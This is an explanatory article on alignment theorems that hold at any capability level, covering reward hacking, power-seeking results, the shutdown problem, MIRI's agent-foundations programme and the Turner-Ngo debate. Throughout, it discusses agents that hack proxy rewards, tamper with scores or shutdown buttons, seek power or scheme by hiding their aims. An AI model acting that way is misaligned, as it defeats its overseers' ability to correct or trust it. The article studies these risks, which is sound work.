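# Alignment theory results that hold at any level of AI capability

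## What it means for a result to hold at every level of capability

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers, or the people the systems affect, actually want. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments on existing systems. A smaller part consists of theorems, which researchers prove from explicit assumptions about an agent and its surroundings. Some of these theorems hold for every agent that satisfies the assumptions, however capable it is, so in principle a researcher could prove them years before anyone builds an agent to which they matter. Researchers disagree about how much these theorems establish, mostly because they disagree about whether the assumptions fit real systems.

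### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that takes actions in an environment, such as a person or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Theorists usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines as having six parts. The first two are the set of states the world can be in and the set of actions the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

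A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, or the probabilities with which it does each thing. The value of a policy π is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, which gives it eight policies. The owner cares about the three rooms equally, so the true objective gives one point for each clean room. Suppose the robot's reward function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, that counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 under the proxy and 1 under the true objective, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true objective. A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic therefore raises its proxy score and leaves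 the house dirtier. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" when some switch between policies raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If the proxy counted the attic and the bedroom, no such switch would exist among the eight policies, even though the proxy would still leave out the kitchen.

An optimizer is any process that moves outcomes towards higher scores on some objective, whether by search, planning or training. Optimization pressure is how strongly the optimizer selects for high scores. This pressure matters because of Goodhart's law, the general observation that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose success is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, that relation may not last, since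 pouring bleach away scores as well as cleaning with it.

### What anyone can know in advance

Engineers normally learn how a machine fails by building it and watching. Nobody can do this with a system more capable than any that exists. Experiments on weaker systems are evidence about a stronger one only if there is reason to think it will behave similarly. Applying a theorem doesn't require that assumption, but it does require a reason to think the future system will satisfy the theorem's own assumptions.

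In 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. His result applies to all the computers built since, however fast they are, which makes it a precedent for alignment results that hold at any level of capability. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) gathered more than forty results and conjectures that they thought relevant to AI, from logic, control theory, economics and other fields. They sorted them by mechanism into five groups: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. They list Goodhart's law as unproven, though theorists have proved several versions of it for particular models.

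For the question of capability it is more useful to sort alignment theorems by what they range over. Four kinds cover the main candidates.

- An information bound is a theorem that the available data cannot settle a question. It ranges over all learners. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a full account of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with every possible reward function, as long as the learner assumes nothing about how the person plans.
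- A limit result is a theorem about what happens as optimization pressure grows without bound. It ranges over optimizers and over starting points, but only at the far end of the scale. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved for one class of worlds that every human value function has a proxy that is as close to it as one likes almost everywhere, and that still drives human value to its minimum in the limit.
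- An inconsistency result is a theorem that no agent or design can have all of several listed properties. It ranges over every agent that meets the theorem's conditions. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved theorems on why it is hard for an agent to pursue goals competently, shut down at the press of a button and leave the button alone.
- A tendency result is a theorem that most goals, counted in a stated way, lead to a certain behaviour. It ranges over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

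### Where capability enters the proof

Only some of these theorems are strictly independent of capability, meaning that they apply to weak and strong systems alike. Information bounds are the clearest case. A system told only that two numbers add up to 5 cannot work out which numbers they were, however capable it is, because 1 and 4 have the same sum as 2 and 3. Brcic and Yampolskiy explain in general terms that the step from the source to the data has destroyed information, which more data of the same kind does not restore.

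Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows a person's policy perfectly, so skill at learning cannot matter. They treat the policy as the output of a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Methods that infer reward from behaviour will therefore fail to single out a reasonable reward function "no matter how powerful they become", unless somebody supplies assumptions from outside the data. A weaker learner faces the same problem and must also learn the policy.

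The bound on knowledge is the same for all learners, but the damage that may follow from the ambiguity grows with what the agent can do. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow an earlier theorem about regret, which is the value lost compared with the best achievable outcome under the true objective. Whatever the ignorant agent does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out. The worst possible regret is larger where the agent can change more.

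Limit results depend on capability by construction. Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as a map that takes a starting distribution over states of the world, a target value function g and a number k, and returns a new distribution. The number k is the optimizing power. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. The expected value of g never falls as k rises, and as k grows without bound, nearly all the probability ends up on states where g is close to its highest value. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which gives each state x a probability proportional to p(x)·e^(k·g(x)), where p(x) is its starting probability.

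Their railway example shows what the limit leaves open. An agent controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. People put the value of both trains going straight at 0.9, of one or the other turning at 0.7 or 0.4, and of both turning, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent's value function agrees on the first three outcomes but gives the crash 1.0. Suppose that the crash starts out with a probability of 1 per cent and the other outcomes with 33 per cent each. The Boltzmann formula then gives these figures:

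| Optimizing power k | Probability of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.001 |

The limit is zero for any optimizer and any starting probabilities, provided that none of them is zero. But at k = 10, people do better with the faulty agent than with no optimization. The theorem establishes the limit but not the point where the decline begins, which depends on the starting probabilities.

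In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy brings about catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They also prove, under a mild condition, that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can beat that harmless baseline using a proxy that carries very little information about the true objective. Applying a limit result to a weak system is therefore a misreading, and for some weak systems the opposite conclusion holds.

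Inconsistency results are strict in form, because an agent cannot have properties that contradict one another, however intelligent it is. But their conditions can still depend on capability. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent chooses by backward induction, meaning that it predicts what it would do at the next step in each case and uses those predictions to choose now. The theorem does not cover a simple program that makes no such predictions. The proof also does not show that agents come to satisfy the condition as they grow more capable.

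Different versions of the tendency results treat capability differently. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents, which fixes capability at its maximum. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive for at least one more step, but a clumsy player may not manage to do so. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This brings the theorem somewhat closer to strict independence from capability. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a gap remains between what would serve most goals and what agents will do. For example, money would help with many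 of a person's goals, but it does not follow that the person will rob a bank.

### Three questions for any such theorem

A small change in what "any" ranges over can reverse a result. In the earlier cleaning robot example, where the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, raising the proxy score never lowers the true score among the eight fixed choices of rooms. This changes if the robot can randomize. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic only when a coin lands heads, its expected proxy score is 0.5 and its expected true score is 1.5. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to that policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all policies, including randomized ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two gives every policy the same value. Over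 any finite set of policies, however, there is at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of a proxy and a true objective.

The order of "every" and "some" also matters. Cross and colleagues show that for every value function there is some disastrous proxy, but they note that this leaves open how likely training is to produce one. The order matters in results on verification too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof that, for architectures general enough to run any computation, it is undecidable whether a system has a given alignment property on all inputs. This means that no single procedure answers the question correctly for every such system. The paper adds that a particular restricted system may still be easy to check.

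A theorem may have half a dozen assumptions, most of them harmless, while its proof depends mainly on one. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the six assumptions behind one of Thornley's theorems. He leaves five unchallenged, including that preferences are transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). He objects to the sixth, that the agent cares only about what results and not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that minds disobeying a request to shut down would violate this assumption. Sometimes the assumption that matters is unstated. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that certain impossibility theorems in their collection were too specific or rested on implicit assumptions, and they marked a proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding under degenerate conditions.

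It is easy to imagine how to test whether a real system meets some of the assumptions. For example, a researcher can check whether a model's preference between two options changes when the other available options change. For other assumptions, such as those about the optimizing power k, it is hard to say what a test would measure. Replacing k by its square everywhere turns one valid optimizer into another, so k has no unit and the theorem can't be used to place an actual model at 10 or at 50. Real systems may also differ in kind from the agents in the proofs. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. Marklund and colleagues observe that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system's parameters before deployment. Such a system is not explicitly optimizing any objective when people use it, and whether it behaves as though it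 were is an open question.

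## The view that general theory can be worked out first

Some researchers think theorists should start working out how to align highly capable AI before it exists, even though nobody can yet say what it will look like. The best-known group with this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that for years specialized in the mathematics of idealized agents, a field now known as agent foundations. Its leaders later judged that their research had failed, but other researchers still defend several of their reasons for starting it.

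### MIRI's guiding question

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, explained in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) how the institute chose its problems. Its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. They kept the problems that mathematicians could start on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. Soares expected little disagreement about these filters. He thought his controversial claim was that solutions to such problems would help people build safer AI whatever its architecture.

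Soares's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with internet access and robotic factories, whose only task is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, and Soares assumes that nobody minds what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Even so, he wrote that nobody knows what program to run on it.

The difficulty is easier to see by comparison with a task that comes with a score. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A brute-force program can treat every possible computer program up to some level of complexity as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the answers they predict will score highest. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition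 of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, works in roughly this way. It would need an impossible amount of computing power, but it can choose answers using only the scores the hypotheses predict, regardless of how the hypotheses work internally.

The diamond-maker isn't given a score. It has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and check their bonds, but the brute-force method supplies only opaque, unlabeled programs. It also has to keep track of diamond after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and rebuilds its model. Adding a box that scores the diamonds doesn't help if the box is breakable, because the highest-scoring plan is very likely to involve opening the box and tampering with the score.

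In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list several gaps of this kind. One is the shutdown problem, the subject of Thornley's later theorems. But most of the agenda's problems require definitions and designs, not impossibility proofs. An example is how a reasoner should handle mathematical statements that it lacks the resources to prove or disprove. The case for working out theory first is therefore broader than the case for any particular limit result or information bound.

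### The argument from unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues in *Unbounded analysis* that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with a limited amount. He and Soares both illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because in chess, unlike in a calculation, no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No real computer could finish that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. But Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess program had to do.

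The logic is sound. Any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one, so a solution that works for the small computer also works for the large one. But it doesn't follow that people must solve the brute-force case first to build a safe system. The brute-force agent breaks open the box because it is powerful enough to find that plan, while an agent too weak to open the box keeps answering questions. Marklund and colleagues' result about agents with limited capabilities supports the same conclusion. Even if theorists fail to find a safe design that uses all of an unlimited computer, there may be safe designs that use very little of it. To rule those out, the argument must also assume that the systems people build will be powerful enough to find the dangerous plans.

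The argument also depends on the missing theory being necessary for alignment in particular. The chess analogy is awkward here because Poe's confusion would have stopped him from writing any chess program at all, while confusion about intelligence hasn't stopped people from building capable neural networks. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practice has often come before theory, and that heuristics nobody fully understands might be enough to produce superintelligence. But they claimed that people would be unlikely to succeed in aligning a system built that way.

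Yudkowsky acknowledges that some mistakes go unnoticed because nobody can run the code, and that a theorist can simplify away the thing that was confusing. For example, one of MIRI's problems is how an agent could build a successor that keeps the agent's goals. This becomes trivial if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the agent, and the case that matters is a successor at least as capable. Yudkowsky's remedy is to write down what the bad solution left out and require it in the next one. He regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign.

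### The argument from the best case

MIRI often compared alignment to aiming a rocket. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* divides a Moon landing into three parts: getting off the Earth safely, choosing where to land, and working out how to reach that spot. MIRI compared its own work to the third part.

Yudkowsky developed the comparison in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), set in a world that has aircraft but neither calculus nor a theory of orbits. Beth, a mathematician, is trying to find out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso, a sceptic, objects that nobody plans to fire spaceplanes out of cannons, and that pilots can steer as they go. Beth replies that anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.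 She adds that the real world is more complicated than her model, but that this doesn't make the Moon any easier to reach. She doesn't demand certainty, and would give a thoroughly understood proposal that ought to work in good conditions perhaps an 85 per cent chance at best, but she puts the chances of one that merely sounds plausible at roughly zero.

Those figures come from Beth's convictions, and the dialogue offers no independent support for them. The dialogue vividly explains how little MIRI thought people understood, but it gives readers little reason to accept that alignment resembles aiming a rocket if they already doubt it.

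The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy made the underlying argument more directly in a reply to Alex Turner. Turner had proved the power-seeking theorems with colleagues, but later came to think that alignment researchers misunderstood reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. He thinks such training does not in general produce a system that tries to maximize reward. Kosoy accepts that deep learning often misses the policy with the highest reward, but that policy is still what the algorithms' designers are aiming for. If it would be misaligned, Kosoy thinks missing it is very unlikely to yield a system that is aligned and still highly capable, just as errors in the calculations are unlikely to get a rocket to the Moon.

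The argument works where errors have no tendency to push towards the target. But in the railway example of Cross and colleagues, falling short of the ideal is what keeps people safe. The argument therefore depends heavily on Kosoy's condition that the system remain highly capable, which is meant to exclude such cases. Kosoy's reason is that an AI able to protect people from other dangerous AI would need to keep learning and to plan for long-term consequences, and such a system is close to the theorists' ideal. The argument would fail if a system could be that capable and still lack the feature that makes the ideal agent dangerous.

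Analyzing a design under the best assumptions can show engineers that they should discard it, but not that it will work in practice.

### Why testing might not be enough

An obvious alternative is to test AI designs. A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* asked why researchers shouldn't start with a hundred childlike AIs and keep the safest designs as the population grows more intelligent.

MIRI's answer drew partly on a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillator. One of the designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors a human engineer would rely on. A simulation that included only the features the engineers thought relevant would never have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein concluded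 that people also need to understand precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and why that particular system can be expected to solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but they thought theorists could already work on the first.

The circuit shows that tests can miss things, but not that a stronger system will differ from a weaker one in ways that tests can't anticipate. Soares argued for this second claim in 2022, in a critique of other researchers' plans. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to carry over to many new domains but its alignment does not. Human abilities grew rapidly after people began to store knowledge in culture instead of genes. He wrote that an AI may likewise make its largest gains outside the training process that its developers use to correct it.

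Soares expects monitoring tools to fail at the same point. He compares them to the tools of imaginary scientists who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and learn to decode vision very well. Those tools would suddenly be inadequate when one species invented language and began to think about topology. He doesn't expect much more warning than people already have, and he thinks the remedy will have to be something like "understanding and mastery" of how minds work.

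This argument depends on a forecast that AI abilities will grow abruptly. If they grow gradually instead, each generation of systems is a fairly good guide to the next, and developers can correct their methods as they go. Soares supports the forecast mainly with analogies from human evolution, which is a single case and a very different process. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, wrote in *What just happened?* (2026) that events had vindicated those who expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally did. Slow progress can still lead to unfamiliar systems, but it gives experimenters more chances to notice that a method is starting to fail.

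Even a sharp break would not by itself favour theorems, because the new system might not satisfy their assumptions. Soares himself gives credit to work that isn't pure theory, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), if researchers pursue it ambitiously enough. A participant in the discussion *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* grants that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but calls it a trap to infer that researchers can learn almost nothing about one from current systems.

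### The argument from time

Beth calls the aiming problem urgent because it will probably take the most total time. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that human science could solve all the difficulties he lists if it had a century and unlimited retries. He fears that people will have neither, because a failure on the first critical attempt may leave nobody alive to try again. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but they thought that making no preparations was much riskier.

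This view justifies starting early only if the theory is slow work that later researchers could not do much faster. Soares estimated in 2022 that at the previous decade's rate of progress, it would take a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He added that only three to six people had been trying, and that fifty might do better. If so, funding more researchers could have made up some of the lost time.

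Using AI for the theoretical work might save time. Soares and Fallenstein thought this unsafe for the central problems, because an agent with a motive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design an agent without that motive. They also doubted that people could delegate a task they didn't understand. Before probability theory existed, for instance, it would have been hard to tell a machine to find good ways of revising its confidence in a claim, or to judge the result. These are good reasons not to hand over the whole problem, but they apply less to using AI to prove a theorem that humans have already stated, because people can check the proof. Ngo reports that the AI company Anthropic has been pushing to automate alignment research. He expects such work to speed up AI capabilities too, which would shorten the time available.

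### Theory for systems that nobody designed

After language models drew most safety researchers towards experiments, Yudkowsky himself said that too little time remained for agent foundations to have much effect. David Manheim, who works on AI risk, has called that conclusion premature, because nobody knows how much time is left and a short deadline makes every approach less likely to succeed. He argues that if practical methods and regulation keep the first human-level systems under control for a decade or two, mathematicians could use that time to prepare for much more intelligent successors, for which he thinks those methods will not be enough. He adds that many experimental projects investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier, and that few mathematicians would be equally useful doing machine learning.

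Manheim doesn't expect the theory to make anything safe within a few years. His argument depends on the stopgap working until the theory is ready. He also considers the work low-risk because it contributes little to AI capabilities. One commenter who otherwise agreed with him was less sure of this, and had kept several ideas about agents private for over a year for fear that they would help people build more capable agents.

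Ngo, who had earlier raised objections to this kind of theory, now defends it on different grounds from MIRI's. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had used the term "prosaic AGI" for human-level AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, for example by scaling up neural networks. Ngo thinks this framing led researchers to overlook an option. They tended to assume that they had to either try to understand intelligence and build an aligned system from scratch, or accept neural networks and align them with equally ordinary methods. In the option Ngo describes, people build an AI without understanding intelligence and then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. He suggests this was easy to overlook because Christiano treated building and aligning as consecutive steps, while in practice developers apply alignment methods throughout training.

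This version is less demanding than MIRI's, because nobody has to replace deep learning with a design that humans understand from the start. But if a theory describes goals, beliefs or plans, researchers must be able to find and change whatever corresponds to them in a trained network, a requirement that MIRI's original plan could partly avoid. Ngo doesn't describe a way to do this. The theory is also unfinished. *Agent foundations*, a recent essay defending the field, says that researchers in it are still working out which mathematical objects they should study.

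## The view that theorems about ideal optimizers miss trained models

Critics of theorems about ideal agents, who rarely dispute the proofs, argue that a trained neural network is a different kind of thing from an ideal optimizer, so studying the ideal may leave someone understanding the network less well than before. Richard Ngo raised this objection with Alex Turner in an online exchange about Turner's power-seeking theorems. Turner resisted it at first but later conceded.

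### Ngo's objection and Turner's reply

Turner first claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals, such as staying safe to keep collecting reward. Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent comes about. He agreed that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop such goals if a developer trained it on a random reward function. But developers start from a neural network with random weights. On a random reward function, it would probably soon get stuck in mediocre behaviour that small changes can't improve, without ever forming anything like a goal. Developers also choose the rewards at every stage between that network and a highly intelligent agent, so Ngo thought they might end up with an agent that was intelligent but lacked whatever it takes to be ambitious on a large scale.

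Turner said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies, which collect the most reward possible, and agreed that the path training takes also matters. Ngo then objected to thinking about optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing a vast amount, so the optimal policy doesn't help predict what real people do.

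Turner gave two reasons for studying the optimum anyway. First, developers often use learning algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually. He admitted that the proofs he had in mind cover only "tabular" algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of the interesting proofs carry over to neural networks, which have to estimate values for states they haven't encountered. Second, Turner argued that optimal behaviour is easier to analyze, and that anyone who can't understand it has little hope of understanding suboptimal behaviour. Ngo disagreed, saying that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, such as that it wasn't going to take over the world.

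Turner compared his method to the physicists' joke about the spherical cow. A theorist who starts with an idealized model, and then considers which real differences matter enough to add, does better than one who refuses to think about idealized models.

The central argument against these theorems is Ngo's answer that a model isn't useful just because it is simple. He argued that some simple models describe a different phenomenon that happens to look the same in an extreme case. In his view, AIXI, the ideal agent that tests every possible program, is brute-force search rather than intelligence, and the two look alike only when computing power is infinite. He called an optimal tabular policy a cheat sheet rather than skill at a task.

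Arithmetic shows the difference. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 100 million entries. A child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can give the same answers. Someone who studied only the table would not learn that the child can also add five-digit numbers, which the table doesn't cover, or that the child makes mistakes when tired.

Ngo made the same point by extending Turner's joke about modeling a cow as a sphere. In Ngo's version, Turner can do this only by making the cow infinitely heavy, so the model that seems to predict the cow will roll downhill actually predicts that it will swallow the hill.

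### What Turner took back

Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his own work much less influential. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blamed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward.

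Turner has not withdrawn the mathematics and still thinks the theorems are informative. In his note he suggested that they apply to an agent's internal utility function, meaning the goals by which it compares plans, defined in terms of the agent's own concepts. On this reading, the theorems concern agents that make decisions according to, say, how many diamonds will result, whatever reward signal trained them. He prefers the 2022 sequel, which dropped the assumption of optimality, and thinks that it, unlike the original, has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

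If training produces a system that plans towards goals of its own, the theorems may help predict what it will do, but they can't show that training produces such a system.

One researcher told Turner that the original paper was still useful for persuading machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. Being persuasive isn't evidence that the paper describes real systems, and if the paper is misleading, its persuasiveness makes the problem worse.

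### How to tell whether a simplification misleads

Ngo's objection would be too strong if it ruled out every idealization. Physicists use frictionless planes and perfect spheres, and this works because a nearly round object rolls almost as a sphere does. An alignment theorist can check whether a result about an ideal optimizer also holds approximately near the ideal by working out what happens as optimization increases. It does not hold in the railway example of Cross and colleagues, where moderate optimization has the opposite effect from optimization in the limit.

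The best reply to Ngo's complaint about optimality is another check Turner proposed during the exchange, which is to ask whether the ideal agent's behaviour depends on abilities that only an ideal agent has. If some convoluted series of actions would give whoever performed it the powers of a god, it would be optimal for the vast majority of agents to perform it at once, but real agents wouldn't do so because they would never find it. Avoiding shutdown doesn't require such abilities. People can see that most goals go better if the agent keeps running, so an agent at least as clever as people can see it too.

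This check covers what an agent can work out, but not what it wants. Ngo pointed out that the distribution of goals that networks learn may be very different from the distribution of reward functions in a theorem. For example, neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan for consequences. They could then do well on almost any reward function during training without learning to seek power. Turner agreed that this point was important.

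Thorstad uses a third check, which is to describe the same situation differently and see whether the result still holds. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Most reward functions then favour avoiding it, because the agent has more options elsewhere. Thorstad replaces the single state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

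Thorstad thinks this leaves a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy substitute for an off switch. If a sophisticated agent would instead regard counting sheep there as much the same as being off, then the number of states in the diagram is not a good guide to its behaviour. The second possibility is much more plausible. That doesn't refute Turner's later reading, on which the states that matter are the ones the agent itself distinguishes. But the diagram doesn't show which states those are, so a theorist would have to find out how a particular agent represents its options.

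This style of reasoning can also be tested on a question whose answer is known. Turner's 2024 essay quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who did this with an argument that training will probably produce AI that schemes, meaning it hides its real aims. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal and still score well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals, so there are more ways to be a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that there are also far more ways for a network to memorize its training examples and fail on everything else than to learn the general rule. Yet networks trained on four-digit addition do learn to add, even though the share of functions that fit the training examples and also get over half of the new sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

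This shows that counting possible functions is a bad way to predict what training produces, though it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, accepted the point about functions but said his own argument had counted settings of the network's parameters. Turner doubts that anybody understands those settings well enough to count them. In a footnote, he described his own two power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments, a harsher judgment than the one in his note to Ngo.

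### The argument from feedback

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more generally against working theory out in advance. Every step of an argument has a great many valid next steps, and most of them lead nowhere useful. The premises are uncertain, so errors pile up unless observations correct them. Natural selection follows from a few facts that people could have noticed at any time: offspring resemble their parents, some individuals leave more offspring than others, and inherited traits partly determine which. Nobody combined these into a worked-out theory until Darwin and Wallace. Millidge wrote that fields without fresh evidence tend to split into schools around charismatic founders, whose followers fill in details and argue with rival schools for generations.

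He added that practice usually comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't begin to explain the limits of such engines until the early nineteenth century.

Mathematical proofs are partly exempt from this, because other people or computers can check each step without an experiment, but the definitions are not exempt. Turner and colleagues first considered measuring an agent's power by the average value it could achieve across a range of goals. They changed this measure because it credited the agent for the state it was already in, and because it tended to grow without bound as the agent gave more weight to the distant future. They defended the final version partly by showing that it matches intuition in cases where a rival measure does not. Logic and intuition guided these choices, not observations of trained agents. Thorstad objects that an agent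 has more power in this sense whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand whether or when agents that seek such power disempower others.

The best reply is that people can refute some claims just by thinking. Turner's example is the claim that a superintelligence bent on making paperclips would keep humans around to trade with. The claim fails once somebody thinks of a plan that yields more paperclips, such as taking the humans' resources, because the superintelligence can think of that plan too. This method works well for refuting proposals, but it helps less in choosing a definition, because there may be nothing that contradicts a bad one.

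Millidge's history is also less one-sided than his conclusion. He counts general relativity as a success of reasoning ahead of evidence, and he notes that physicists had most of the theory of nuclear weapons before anyone built one. He concedes that a fifty-year wait for theory, like the one after James Watt's improvements to the steam engine, would probably be fatal with superintelligence. He still thinks people need theory for their methods to work on stronger systems. He wants researchers to induce deception and similar faults in models too weak to be dangerous, and to build theory from what they find. He says he would share Yudkowsky's pessimism if weak models turned out to be a poor guide to strong ones and nobody could safely contain a strong one long enough to study it.

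### Hand-written goals and learned ones

Early theorists often imagined a programmer writing down a goal that a machine would then pursue literally. Soares's diamond-maker is one example. In another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad argues that nobody should assume a future AI will need its goals specified so crudely, because language models already have a good understanding of what people mean. He gave Russell's task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would infect all living humans to speed up the research. The model refused, replying that the aim was to save lives without creating needless harm.

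This is good evidence that a modern system can understand an instruction that leaves most things unsaid, but weaker evidence about what the system would do. GPT-4o was answering a question about an imaginary case and could not have infected anybody. A person can explain exactly why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Language models have made it much less plausible that AI will misunderstand people, but an AI may understand what people want and still not do it.

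The objection also affects some theorems more than others. Armstrong and Mindermann's information bound is about learning values from human behaviour, so it does not depend on anyone writing the goal down. The power-seeking theorems cover reward functions from any source, but they describe *most* reward functions, and Thorstad observes that their model includes neither training nor value learning. If human text and feedback make some goals much more likely than others, what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals that training produces.

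Turner criticizes what the older literature said about reinforcement learning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that this method looked unpromising for making AI safe, because an intelligent system would tend to seize control of its own reward signal. Developers later used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, and Turner counts such methods among the best current tools for alignment. Other researchers replied that Bostrom meant a different method, in which a system acts in the world by itself and receives reward based on the results.

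Developers now reward models for getting results on tasks such as coding, which is closer to the training Bostrom described. Turner's essay explicitly excludes systems deliberately trained as autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about very long training of that kind, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, since people who train for agency may well get it. His criticism of the older theory is therefore strongest for models that mainly imitate human text, and weaker for the agents that developers now build from them.

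### Theory about trained networks

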